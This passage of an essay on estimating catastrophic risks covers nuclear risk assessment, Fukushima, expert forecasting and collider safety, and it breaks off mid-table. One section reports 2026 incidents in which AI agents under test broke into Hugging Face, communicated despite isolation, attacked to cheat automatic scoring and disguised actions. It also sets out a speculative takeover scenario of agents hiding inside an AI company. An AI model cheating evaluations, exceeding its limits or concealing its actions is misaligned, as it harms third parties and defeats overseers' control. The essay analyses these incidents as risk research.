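Clauset and Woodard (2013) applied this approach to more than 13,000 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007. They estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance of at least one attack as deadly as those of 11 September 2001 over that period. An attack that seemed unprecedented was therefore within the range expected from smaller attacks.

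The further the extrapolation goes, the more it depends on *α*. With 100 accidents, a 95 per cent confidence interval for *α* might run from 0.8 to 1.2. The share of accidents costing over $1 billion would then be anywhere from 1 in 250 to 1 in 4,000.

A more basic problem is that large accidents may have a different mechanism from small ones. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, the statistical study of nuclear accidents, found that moderate accidents became rarer after Three Mile Island but the tail became very heavy, with an *α* of 0.55, which means that an accident ten times as costly was only about 3.5 times rarer. The study also found signs of a runaway process that made the largest accidents worse than even this curve predicts, and Fukushima accounted for 60 per cent of the cost of all the accidents. Safety measures may therefore prevent most small failures but do little about the largest,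 so a falling count of precursors can be falsely reassuring.

A small change can make past events irrelevant to future risk, as happens with infectious disease. If each person who catches an animal virus infects 0.9 others on average, outbreaks that start with one person will average ten cases and always die out. If a mutation raises the number to 1.5, a simple model gives a single infection about a 58 per cent chance of starting an epidemic that keeps growing until people intervene or too few are left to infect. No curve fitted to the earlier outbreaks would predict this, because they all died out when each infected person passed the virus to fewer than one other on average.

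Extrapolation can also exaggerate. Small car crashes are common and large ones are rare, but no car crash can kill a million people.

### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack.

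Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were taking a test of hacking skill, and many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it. They joined the attack even though they recognised in their recorded reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Agents disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although the examples investigators saw were small. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

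The incident is direct evidence that current agents can break rules, cooperate on a large scale and tamper with evidence without anyone asking them to. It also had precursors. According to Greenblatt, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI admitted earlier warning signs could have led it to respond sooner.

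OpenAI later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The review was still under way, and Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found. Google, Meta and Anthropic also acknowledged that their models had entered real systems without permission, though according to Tom's Guide they blamed tests that had wrongly left the models connected to the internet. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

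None of this gives the probability of an irreversible loss of control, in which people could no longer stop or correct the agents. Analysts can list the remaining safeguards at a reactor with a broken generator and estimate how likely each is to fail, but nobody has a comparable list for AI agents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* grades incidents by how far agents knowingly exceeded their limits and how much they tried to conceal it. These grades help rank incidents by seriousness, but they don't measure how likely any of them was to become a catastrophe.

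Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, extrapolates more boldly in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She feels that the incident is more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She argues that another jump of the same size could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, which she expects them to be capable of within about six months. They might then draw in newer models and gradually take over the company's work. She also fears that this may be the last clear warning, because later agents will hide their actions better.

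Cotra's scenario is possible, but the incident supports its first steps much better than its last, and completing the early steps doesn't mean the later ones are likely. The agents in July were mostly trying to pass a test, whereas a lasting takeover would require them to pursue a shared aim long after their tasks had ended. One reader suggested in reply to Cotra that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete the task. This is only partly reassuring, because agents with that narrow aim still broke into another company. The disagreement is about whether loss of control would be a larger version of the same behaviour or would need a different mechanism, and the incidents so far can't settle it.

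Better investigations would help. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how much damage the agents did. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that a security company reviewed 59 public incidents and found that only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams point out that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such incidents, and that outsiders examined the OpenAI incident only with the company's consent.

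METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Its president, Chris Painter, also asked for more public information about how well safeguards work, as Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. Without that information, even a complete count of incidents would not be enough to estimate the risk, which also depends on how likely the remaining safeguards are to fail.

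## Estimating the risk from component failures and expert judgement

Investigators of a near miss can see how far the accident got, but they have to estimate how likely it was to go further. Engineers usually do this with probabilistic risk assessment, which computes the chance of a catastrophe from the chances of the component failures that could lead to it. Reactors rarely melt down, but their pumps and valves fail often enough for people to count the failures. Where nobody has counted them, analysts ask experts to estimate how likely the failures are.

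### From a starting event to a meltdown

Analysts first list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power, and estimate how often each one happens. For each starting event they draw an event tree, which runs forward in time and branches wherever a safety system works or fails. To estimate how often a system fails, they draw a fault tree, which runs backwards from the failure to the component faults that could cause it. If a system fails only when two parts both fail, analysts multiply the two chances. If either fault is enough, they add the chances, which is nearly exact when both are small.

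Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years and then needs at least one of two safeguards to work. Each safeguard fails once in 10,000 demands. If they fail independently, both will fail together once in 100 million demands, so this route should lead to an accident about once in a billion years. The analyst repeats the calculation for each of the other routes and adds up the accident frequencies.

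Now suppose that 1 per cent of each safeguard's failures have a cause that also disables the other. The chance of a shared failure is 1 per cent of 1 in 10,000, which is 1 in a million. Coincidence adds only about 1 in 100 million. The two safeguards fail together about a hundred times as often as in the first calculation.

A third safeguard of the same kind would hardly help. It would cut the chance of a coincidental failure to 1 in a trillion, but if the shared cause disables all three, the total chance of failure stays at about 1 in a million. The result depends almost entirely on the 1 per cent, which is very hard to measure because operators would have to call on the safeguards a million times, on average, to see one shared failure.

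Common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly independent safeguards for one shared reason. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines when it flew through volcanic ash near Jakarta in 1982. The engines restarted only after the aircraft had descended below the ash cloud. Airlines had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that they taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1996, the guidance computer of an Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. The backup was identical, so it shut down for the same reason within milliseconds, and the rocket broke up.

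Identical parts also tend to wear out at similar times, and a backup that sits idle can break without anyone noticing. Engineers can reduce these dangers by placing safeguards far apart and building them differently, but this only protects against the shared causes they have thought of.

### Fukushima's backup generators

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake disconnected the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid. The plant's emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami more than twice as high as the designers had allowed for flooded the site and stopped all but one of the generators.

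The three reactors that melted had six generators between them. If each generator failed independently once in 100 demands, all six would fail together once in a trillion. But the generators did not fail independently. Most stood in basements, and the same wave reached all of them or the equipment they relied on. One of reactor 2's generators was air-cooled and stood in a separate building. It survived the wave but was useless, because seawater had flooded the electrical panels that connected it to the reactor. The only generator that kept working was at reactor 6. It supplied power to reactors 5 and 6, which were already shut down for maintenance, and neither melted.

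Probabilistic risk assessment can handle an event like this. Analysts could have listed a large tsunami as a starting event and assumed it would almost certainly disable the generators. The estimated risk would then have depended mainly on how often large tsunamis strike that coast. But this works only if analysts include the tsunami and estimate its frequency realistically. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer notes that Fukushima's safety assessments relied on false assumptions about the tsunami risk and the independence of the generators.

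According to Pasman and Rogers, the company's board had received warnings that a high tsunami would threaten the reactors, so this was not a failure of imagination. They add that many major accidents have followed scenarios that people had excluded as too unlikely.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The first official estimate of the chance of a major reactor accident in the United States came from a poll of experts. In 1957, government researchers considered an accident that might kill 3,400 people. The experts put its likelihood at around 1 in a million per reactor per year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, admitted that nobody "will ever know the exact magnitude of this low probability".

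By the early 1970s, engineers in the missile and space programmes had developed fault trees, which seemed to offer a better method. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of about 60 people who spent three years applying them to reactors. Their report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is usually called WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They expected most core melts to kill nobody outside the plant. With 100 reactors running, they expected an accident that killed 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, roughly as often as a meteorite would kill that many. They put the uncertainty in their accident probabilities at a factor of five either way, which for a core melt would mean a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. They admitted they could not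 prove they had included every possible accident, but they thought their systematic search made an important omission unlikely.

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty but could not say by how much.

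Lewis and colleagues found that some of the team's errors understated the risk and others overstated it. The team had treated common-cause failures inadequately, and they doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. But the team had also given operators no credit for improvising during an accident. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama illustrates both problems. It burned through the cables of many safety systems at once, but the operators found another way to get water into the reactor.

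One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be confident that the risk was far below the limit set by experience. The others mostly disagreed, although some had "a nagging uncertainty" that an important accident sequence was missing.

The reviewers were harsher about the summary, the only part that most politicians and journalists read. Tom Wellock, the NRC's historian, explains in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that some officials had wanted the study to prove reactors safe, and that the summary presented its low probabilities with unjustified confidence. The NRC disavowed the summary in January 1979, two months before the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted.

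The nuclear industry thought Lewis and colleagues had criticized the estimate too harshly. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average was probably 12 times too high and at worst less than four times too low. Even in that worst case, the true rate of core melts would be below 1 in 5,000. But the comparison also argued that the error bars were 13 times too small, so both sides agreed that the study had overstated its precision.

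### Predicted and observed meltdowns

Downer cites two estimates of the historical rate of serious meltdowns, both made soon after Fukushima. The physicist M. V. Ramana estimated about one in 3,000 reactor-years, and Taebi and colleagues estimated between one in 1,300 and one in 3,600. These rates are 5 to 16 times the rate Rasmussen's team predicted, and all fall outside the range the team gave.

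The comparison depends partly on what counts as a meltdown. The usual count of three accidents in the industry's roughly 20,000 reactor-years gives a rate of about one per 7,000 reactor-years. Counting each melted core separately raises the count to five, or one per 4,000. Adding the smaller partial meltdowns at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 raises it to eight, or one per 2,500.

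An accident rate calculated just after an accident tends to be too high, because it includes the accident but not the accident-free years that may follow.

If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the industry's record so far should contain about one accident, and the chance of three or more would be 8 per cent. The formula assumes independent accidents, so the three meltdowns caused by a single tsunami count as one. Counting the five cores as five accidents would repeat the mistake about the generators, lowering the chance to 0.4 per cent and seeming to refute the prediction.

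Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled reactors, so it seems unfair to count Chernobyl, which had a very different Soviet design, against their estimate. Without Chernobyl, the chance of at least two accidents at the predicted rate is as high as 26 per cent. American reactors alone have had one meltdown in about 4,500 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one at the predicted rate was about 20 per cent. Fukushima is harder to exclude, because its reactors were closely related in design to those at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, one of the two plants the team examined in detail.

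Later statisticians have mostly concluded that the risk is higher than official figures suggest. In 2016, Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting estimated in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a core melts about once in 3,700 reactor-years, which implied almost a 70 per cent chance of another core melt somewhere in the world within ten years. Ten years have passed without one. There was about a 30 per cent chance of that even if they were right, so it is only weak evidence against their estimate.

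In the same year, the physicist Suvrat Raju used Bayesian methods to compare the accident record with the industry's predictions. He concluded in *Science & Global Security* that the record was enough to reject those predictions with very high confidence, even if safety standards had varied considerably between periods and regions.

The record is much stronger evidence against very low predictions than against Rasmussen's. If the true rate across all reactors had been 1 in a million, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about 1 in 760,000. But manufacturers claim rates below 1 in a million only for their newest designs, which had none of these accidents and have not run nearly long enough to test those claims.

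When the NRC published a study of five American plants in 1990, it warned against relying on calculated core damage rates below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because of the remaining uncertainties in the method. When a calculated rate is much lower than this, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be the larger concern.

### Finding weaknesses without trusting the total

Many defenders of probabilistic risk assessment value the total risk estimate less than what analysts discover while calculating it. Rasmussen's team found that faulty check valves, which are supposed to let water flow in only one direction, were the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in pressurised-water reactors. The valves were dangerous whether the total risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000, and the plants with this problem had dealt with it by the time of the Lewis review.

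The team also found that small leaks of coolant and human error were important sources of risk. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. Six months later, a small leak and human error contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. According to Wellock, the accident rescued the method's reputation, because the team had identified these dangers in advance.

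Analysts can rank possible accidents correctly by likelihood even when their estimate of the total risk is wrong. Suppose they overestimate every component's failure rate threefold. Every accident that requires two independent failures will then seem nine times too likely, so the order of those accidents will not change. The overall ranking may still change if other accidents require only one failure, since those will seem only three times too likely. An accident that nobody has thought of will not appear in the ranking.

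Analysts have continued to find such omissions. By 1990, they had identified a danger from failing seals on reactor coolant pumps and several ways for one safety system to disable another, all of which had been less well understood in 1975. They had also found new ways to stop an accident after it had started, so some omissions had made reactors look more dangerous than they were.

Epstein, who has built such models himself, thinks the models for nuclear plants have become too large for anyone to review, and he calls their numerical results "highly suspect". He thinks the main benefit comes from building the model, because analysts have to ask how each part could fail and what would happen next. But he complains that analysts concentrate on familiar starting events. He wants some people at each plant to question the model's assumptions and use it to try out strange combinations of failures.

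This is a good defence of using the method to make reactors safer, but deciding whether a reactor is safe enough to build requires knowing roughly how much risk is left after engineers have fixed every weakness they found.

Trusting the total can also make an accident worse. Downer argues that because officials believed meltdowns were almost impossible, they did little to prepare for them. American evacuation plans dealt with small leaks, and operators built several reactors on the same site, where an accident at one can endanger the others. He also says that WASH-1400 ended official studies of how bad an accident could be. This seems too strong, since Lewis and colleagues credited it with the first systematic calculations of contaminated land and delayed cancers. But a government that doubts its meltdown figures has a good reason to plan for a meltdown.

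### Expert judgement

Some components fail too rarely to provide useful data, so analysts ask experts for probabilities, a practice called expert elicitation. For example, *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report* (Brothers, 2005) assesses a draft that used expert elicitation to estimate how often reactors lose their coolant.

Expert judgement can be very accurate. Lewis and colleagues gave the example of horse racing, where the final betting odds closely match the results over many races. But gamblers and bookmakers see thousands of races and learn each result within minutes, while no expert has had comparable practice at predicting meltdowns.

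When experts disagree, the risk estimate also depends on how analysts combine their judgements. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in a million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1 in 10,000.

In a stranger example from Pasman and Rogers, one expert gives 75 per cent support to the claim that an accident is possible and another gives 30 per cent. A rule from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence, turns these into 83 per cent, higher than either. This makes sense only if the second figure is additional evidence for the claim. If the second expert means that the accident probably can't happen, the combined figure should be lower than 75 per cent.

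Specialists also disagree about whether to give all experts equal weight, let them discuss the question until they approach a consensus, or give more weight to those who do best on test questions with known answers. The last option is appealing because it uses a measured skill, but the test questions must concern events that people can observe.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, studied expert judgement about the end of civilisation by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The other 89 were superforecasters, people who had predicted short-term events unusually well in earlier tournaments.

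Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. They then joined mixed teams and finally read other teams' arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations and accuracy on short-term questions. They could not wait until 2100 to reward the long-term forecasts, so they instead rewarded participants for predicting what others would say.

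The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. The groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that it would cause extinction, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent.

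Months of discussion hardly narrowed these gaps. In a smaller project the institute reported in 2024, people who were worried about AI discussed it for weeks with people who were not. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent.

Comparing people's accuracy on short-term questions has not settled such disagreements. In 2025, after many of the short-term questions had been answered, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. People's accuracy also showed no clear relationship with how likely they thought extinction was.

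Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave only a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems did so in July 2025. This is some reason to prefer the experts' views on how fast AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to prefer their views on extinction, because someone can correctly predict how capable AI will become and still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

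### Why ordinary calibration is not enough

Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Anyone can check this for elections or rainfall by collecting enough forecasts, but not for human extinction, because there is only one civilisation to observe. Finding out whether 1 per cent or 6 per cent was the better estimate of extinction risk would require observing something like 50 similar civilisations for the rest of the century. If the risk were 1 per cent, there would be a 61 per cent chance that all 50 survived, compared with a 5 per cent chance if the risk were 6 per cent.

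A good record on common events is not evidence of skill with tiny probabilities, because the usual scores barely register mistakes about them. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true chance is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the average penalty for the mistake is

(*q* − *p*)².

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in 10,000 is penalised by less than 0.000001 on average, compared with 0.01 for saying 40 per cent when the truth is 50 per cent. Forecasters could therefore overestimate rare risks tenfold on every question and still have excellent records. Other scoring rules penalise this error more heavily, but detecting it reliably would still take thousands of such questions.

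The two kinds of question also require different knowledge. Superforecasters often start from how frequently similar events have happened, which works well for elections and wars. For extinction, there are either no similar events or people can dispute which events count as similar. Experts know more about the possible mechanisms, but people who already fear a technology may be more likely to choose a career studying its dangers. A group of experts may therefore overestimate the risk even if each of them reasons carefully.

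Forecasters can divide a unique event into steps and estimate the chance of each one separately, as engineers do with a reactor. They then have to judge how far the steps depend on one another. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and each has a 20 per cent chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is about 0.03 per cent. If completing the first raises the chance of each later step to 80 per cent, the chance of all five is about 8 per cent, more than 250 times as high.

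## Physical limits and natural analogues

Any estimate built from component failures leaves some chance of catastrophe. Physicists have occasionally tried to show, before the first trial, that a feared catastrophe can't happen. They may cite a physical limit, for example, that a reaction would lose energy faster than it released it. Or they may cite a natural analogue, a process that has already created similar conditions without catastrophe. A sound argument of this kind gives more assurance than any accident-free record we could realistically collect, but it is hard to know whether the argument is sound.

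### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can release energy when they react with each other. If a bomb made the air hot enough, these reactions might heat the surrounding air until it reacted too, and the burning would spread around the world. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division. Calculations persuaded Bethe that such a fire was impossible, and the project tested its first bomb in July 1945.

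A year later, Teller wrote up the argument with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from nuclear reactions with the energy it would lose as its electrons gave off radiation. Nearly all of this radiation would escape because air is so transparent to it. The burning could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react together, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that all the energy released would go into the heated air. Even with these assumptions, the air always lost more energy than the reactions supplied. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that, however hot the air became, no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started".

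The safety margin shrank as the temperature rose. At about 100 billion degrees, energy losses were only 1.6 times the gains. But no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. A heated sphere less than 57 metres in radius would lose too much of the energy from its reactions to sustain them. Heating just the nuclei in a sphere that size to 100 billion degrees would take roughly 23,000 megatons, more than 400 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. The factor of 1.6 also excludes the additional energy that electrons would lose by colliding with light in so large a fireball.

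Konopinski, Marvin and Teller conceded a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way than they had considered. Because their argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called further work highly desirable. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way. Igniting even an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

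None of these calculations gave a probability. But Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, reportedly said in a 1959 interview that he would have cancelled the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the 1946 analysis that would yield such a figure. When Kent enquired in 2000, Bethe replied that Compton had probably made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. An energy-balance argument shows that the risk is zero if its assumptions are right, but it can't give the probability that they are wrong.

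### Castle Bravo

Some of the same laboratory's later calculations were badly wrong. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers expected a yield of five or six megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

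The designers had left out a reaction. About 40 per cent of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which neutrons turn into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically. The rest was lithium-7, which they expected to contribute very little. But neutrons from the explosion turned the lithium-7 into tritium and helium, as The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People* explains, and the extra tritium greatly increased the yield. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site, notes that several other bombs in the test series also far exceeded expectations.

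An overlooked reaction could also have made the atmospheric argument wrong. Bravo's yield was at least 2.5 times the prediction, and an error that large in the rate of nitrogen reactions would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6. But Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, so they could err in either direction, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to set an upper limit, so they chose assumptions that overstated the danger. A cautious limit can hold despite many mistakes that would make a best estimate wrong. It can still fail because of an overlooked process, since nobody can make cautious assumptions about a process they haven't thought of.

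### Cosmic rays and particle colliders

A particle collider drives beams of particles into each other at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, in 2000, some people feared that it might trigger vacuum decay or create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth. When CERN, the European physics laboratory, prepared to open the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008, people worried mostly about microscopic black holes.

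Physicists usually reply that collisions like those in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars. The LHC is designed for collisions of up to 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), while the most energetic cosmic rays cause collisions of more than 100 TeV (Giddings and Mangano, 2008, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*).

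But the survival of the Earth is not enough to prove colliders safe, even leaving aside the survival bias that concerned Tegmark and Bostrom. In a collider, the beams meet head-on, so their motions largely cancel out and a new object may end up moving slowly. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is nearly at rest, so anything it creates keeps flying forward. To create an object of mass *M*, the incoming particle needs an energy of at least

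*M*²/(2*m*),

where *m* is the mass of the proton it hits, and physicists express all three quantities in TeV. For a 14 TeV black hole, this comes to about 100,000 TeV. The black hole would travel within about one part in 100 million of the speed of light. If it had no electric charge, it would hit only about one particle on its way through the Earth and then fly off into space. A black hole from the LHC might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it, and it could then start to grow.

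### White dwarfs and neutron stars

Giddings and Mangano began with the standard reason not to worry, that black holes this small should evaporate almost instantly. Stephen Hawking predicted this evaporation in the 1970s. Some assumptions in his derivation now seem invalid, but physicists have since reached the same result in several other ways. Giddings and Mangano thought the prediction very secure, but they still asked what would happen if it were wrong and the black holes were stable.

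Most microscopic black holes made in particle collisions would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged particles. Matter slows a charged object much more than a neutral one. The Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop ones of well over 100 TeV. The Sun has survived for billions of years, even though cosmic rays would have left many of these black holes inside it.

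A dangerous black hole would therefore have to be stable and also lose its charge. This would be strange, because the loss of charge depends on quantum principles like those that make black holes evaporate. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge but don't evaporate. They could not strictly rule this out, so they also considered black holes that were both stable and neutral.

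The LHC could make black holes only if gravity is much stronger than usual at very short distances, as it would be if space had extra dimensions. A black hole's growth rate would depend on how far this extra strength reached. If it reached less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would not grow dangerous within the natural lifetime of the solar system. The black hole might grow faster if the extra strength reached further.

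In that case, cosmic rays should also have destroyed many dense stars. A white dwarf packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a body the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is far denser. Such stars can stop even fast, neutral black holes, which would then consume the stars. Astronomers know of white dwarfs and neutron stars that have lasted a billion years or more. Giddings and Mangano calculated that these stars could not have survived that long if the extra gravity reached further than about 1.5 nanometres.

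The Earth would be safe at any reach below 20 nanometres, and the age of the stars rules out any reach above 1.5 nanometres, so no dangerous value remains possible. The wide overlap between these ranges allows for some error. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

The limits apply only to the collisions they were calculated for. When physicists proposed a 100 TeV collider, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, redid the safety analysis for the higher energy. They also considered other ways nature might already have made such black holes.

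### Kent's criticism of the RHIC bounds

RHIC's safety reviewers had to decide how small a risk was acceptable. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), media inquiries surged after the physicist Frank Wilczek said a strangelet disaster was "not plausible". He and three other physicists then reviewed the danger for Brookhaven and concluded that theory "firmly excluded" a catastrophe and that there was no reason to delay the collider. A group at CERN also found RHIC safe.

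Both groups backed up the theory with natural analogues. The Brookhaven panel argued that cosmic rays striking the Moon would have destroyed it if dangerous strangelets were easy to make. Under the panel's most cautious assumptions, this put the risk over RHIC's planned ten years at no more than about 1 in 10,000, which the panel called "a comfortable margin of error". It later recalculated this limit as 1 in 100,000. The CERN group used the rate at which stars explode to set a main limit of 1 in 50 million.

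Kent objected that these limits were far too weak for a risk to the whole world. In a world of six billion people, a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to 60,000 expected deaths, and a 1 in 50 million chance amounts to 120. He doubted that anyone would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. The CERN group had also written that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but at the highest risk their limit allowed, running it that long would probably destroy the Earth.

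In a note he added in 2015, Kent guessed that the confusion arose because the Moon's survival sounds extremely reassuring when it is used to rule out a near-certain catastrophe. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be practically impossible. But if the chance of a catastrophe at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays should have made only about one, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of escaping. Its survival is therefore hardly any evidence against a risk of that size. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the risk at 95 per cent confidence would be about 3 in 10,000.

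For comparison, Kent used a British radiation standard that allows a nuclear waste site at most a one in a million yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill six billion people gives a yearly limit of roughly 1 in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵). Counting future generations would make the limit even stricter. The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Others told Kent that he had ignored the benefits of the research. He accepted that benefits could justify taking a risk but denied that they could make it negligible.

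In response to Kent's criticisms, the Brookhaven panel removed the reassuring descriptions of its limits and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. It still regarded the theoretical arguments as sufficient on their own. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no attempt to get them reauthorised. In April 2003, with RHIC already running, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected report.

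Kent seems right that these upper limits on the risk could not justify the experiment by themselves. But they also gave no reason to think it was dangerous, because an upper limit is compatible with any smaller risk. Kent agreed that the risk is zero if current theory is correct. He advised agreeing on an acceptable risk before the experiment and involving experts with no stake in the result.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

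Kent mostly asked whether the calculated limits were low enough. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how much anyone should trust such a calculation, however low its result. A calculated risk is really the risk on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the total risk is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

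The overall risk is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so a flaw does not mean that the catastrophe will happen. The risk if the argument is flawed is the probability someone should assign to the catastrophe after learning that the argument is worthless, given everything else they know.

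Ord and colleagues imagine a safety report that puts the risk at 1 in a billion. They suppose that the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The possibility that the argument is sound then adds just under 1 in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed adds 1 in a million (1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000). The total is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The table shows how the total changes with other inputs.

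| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
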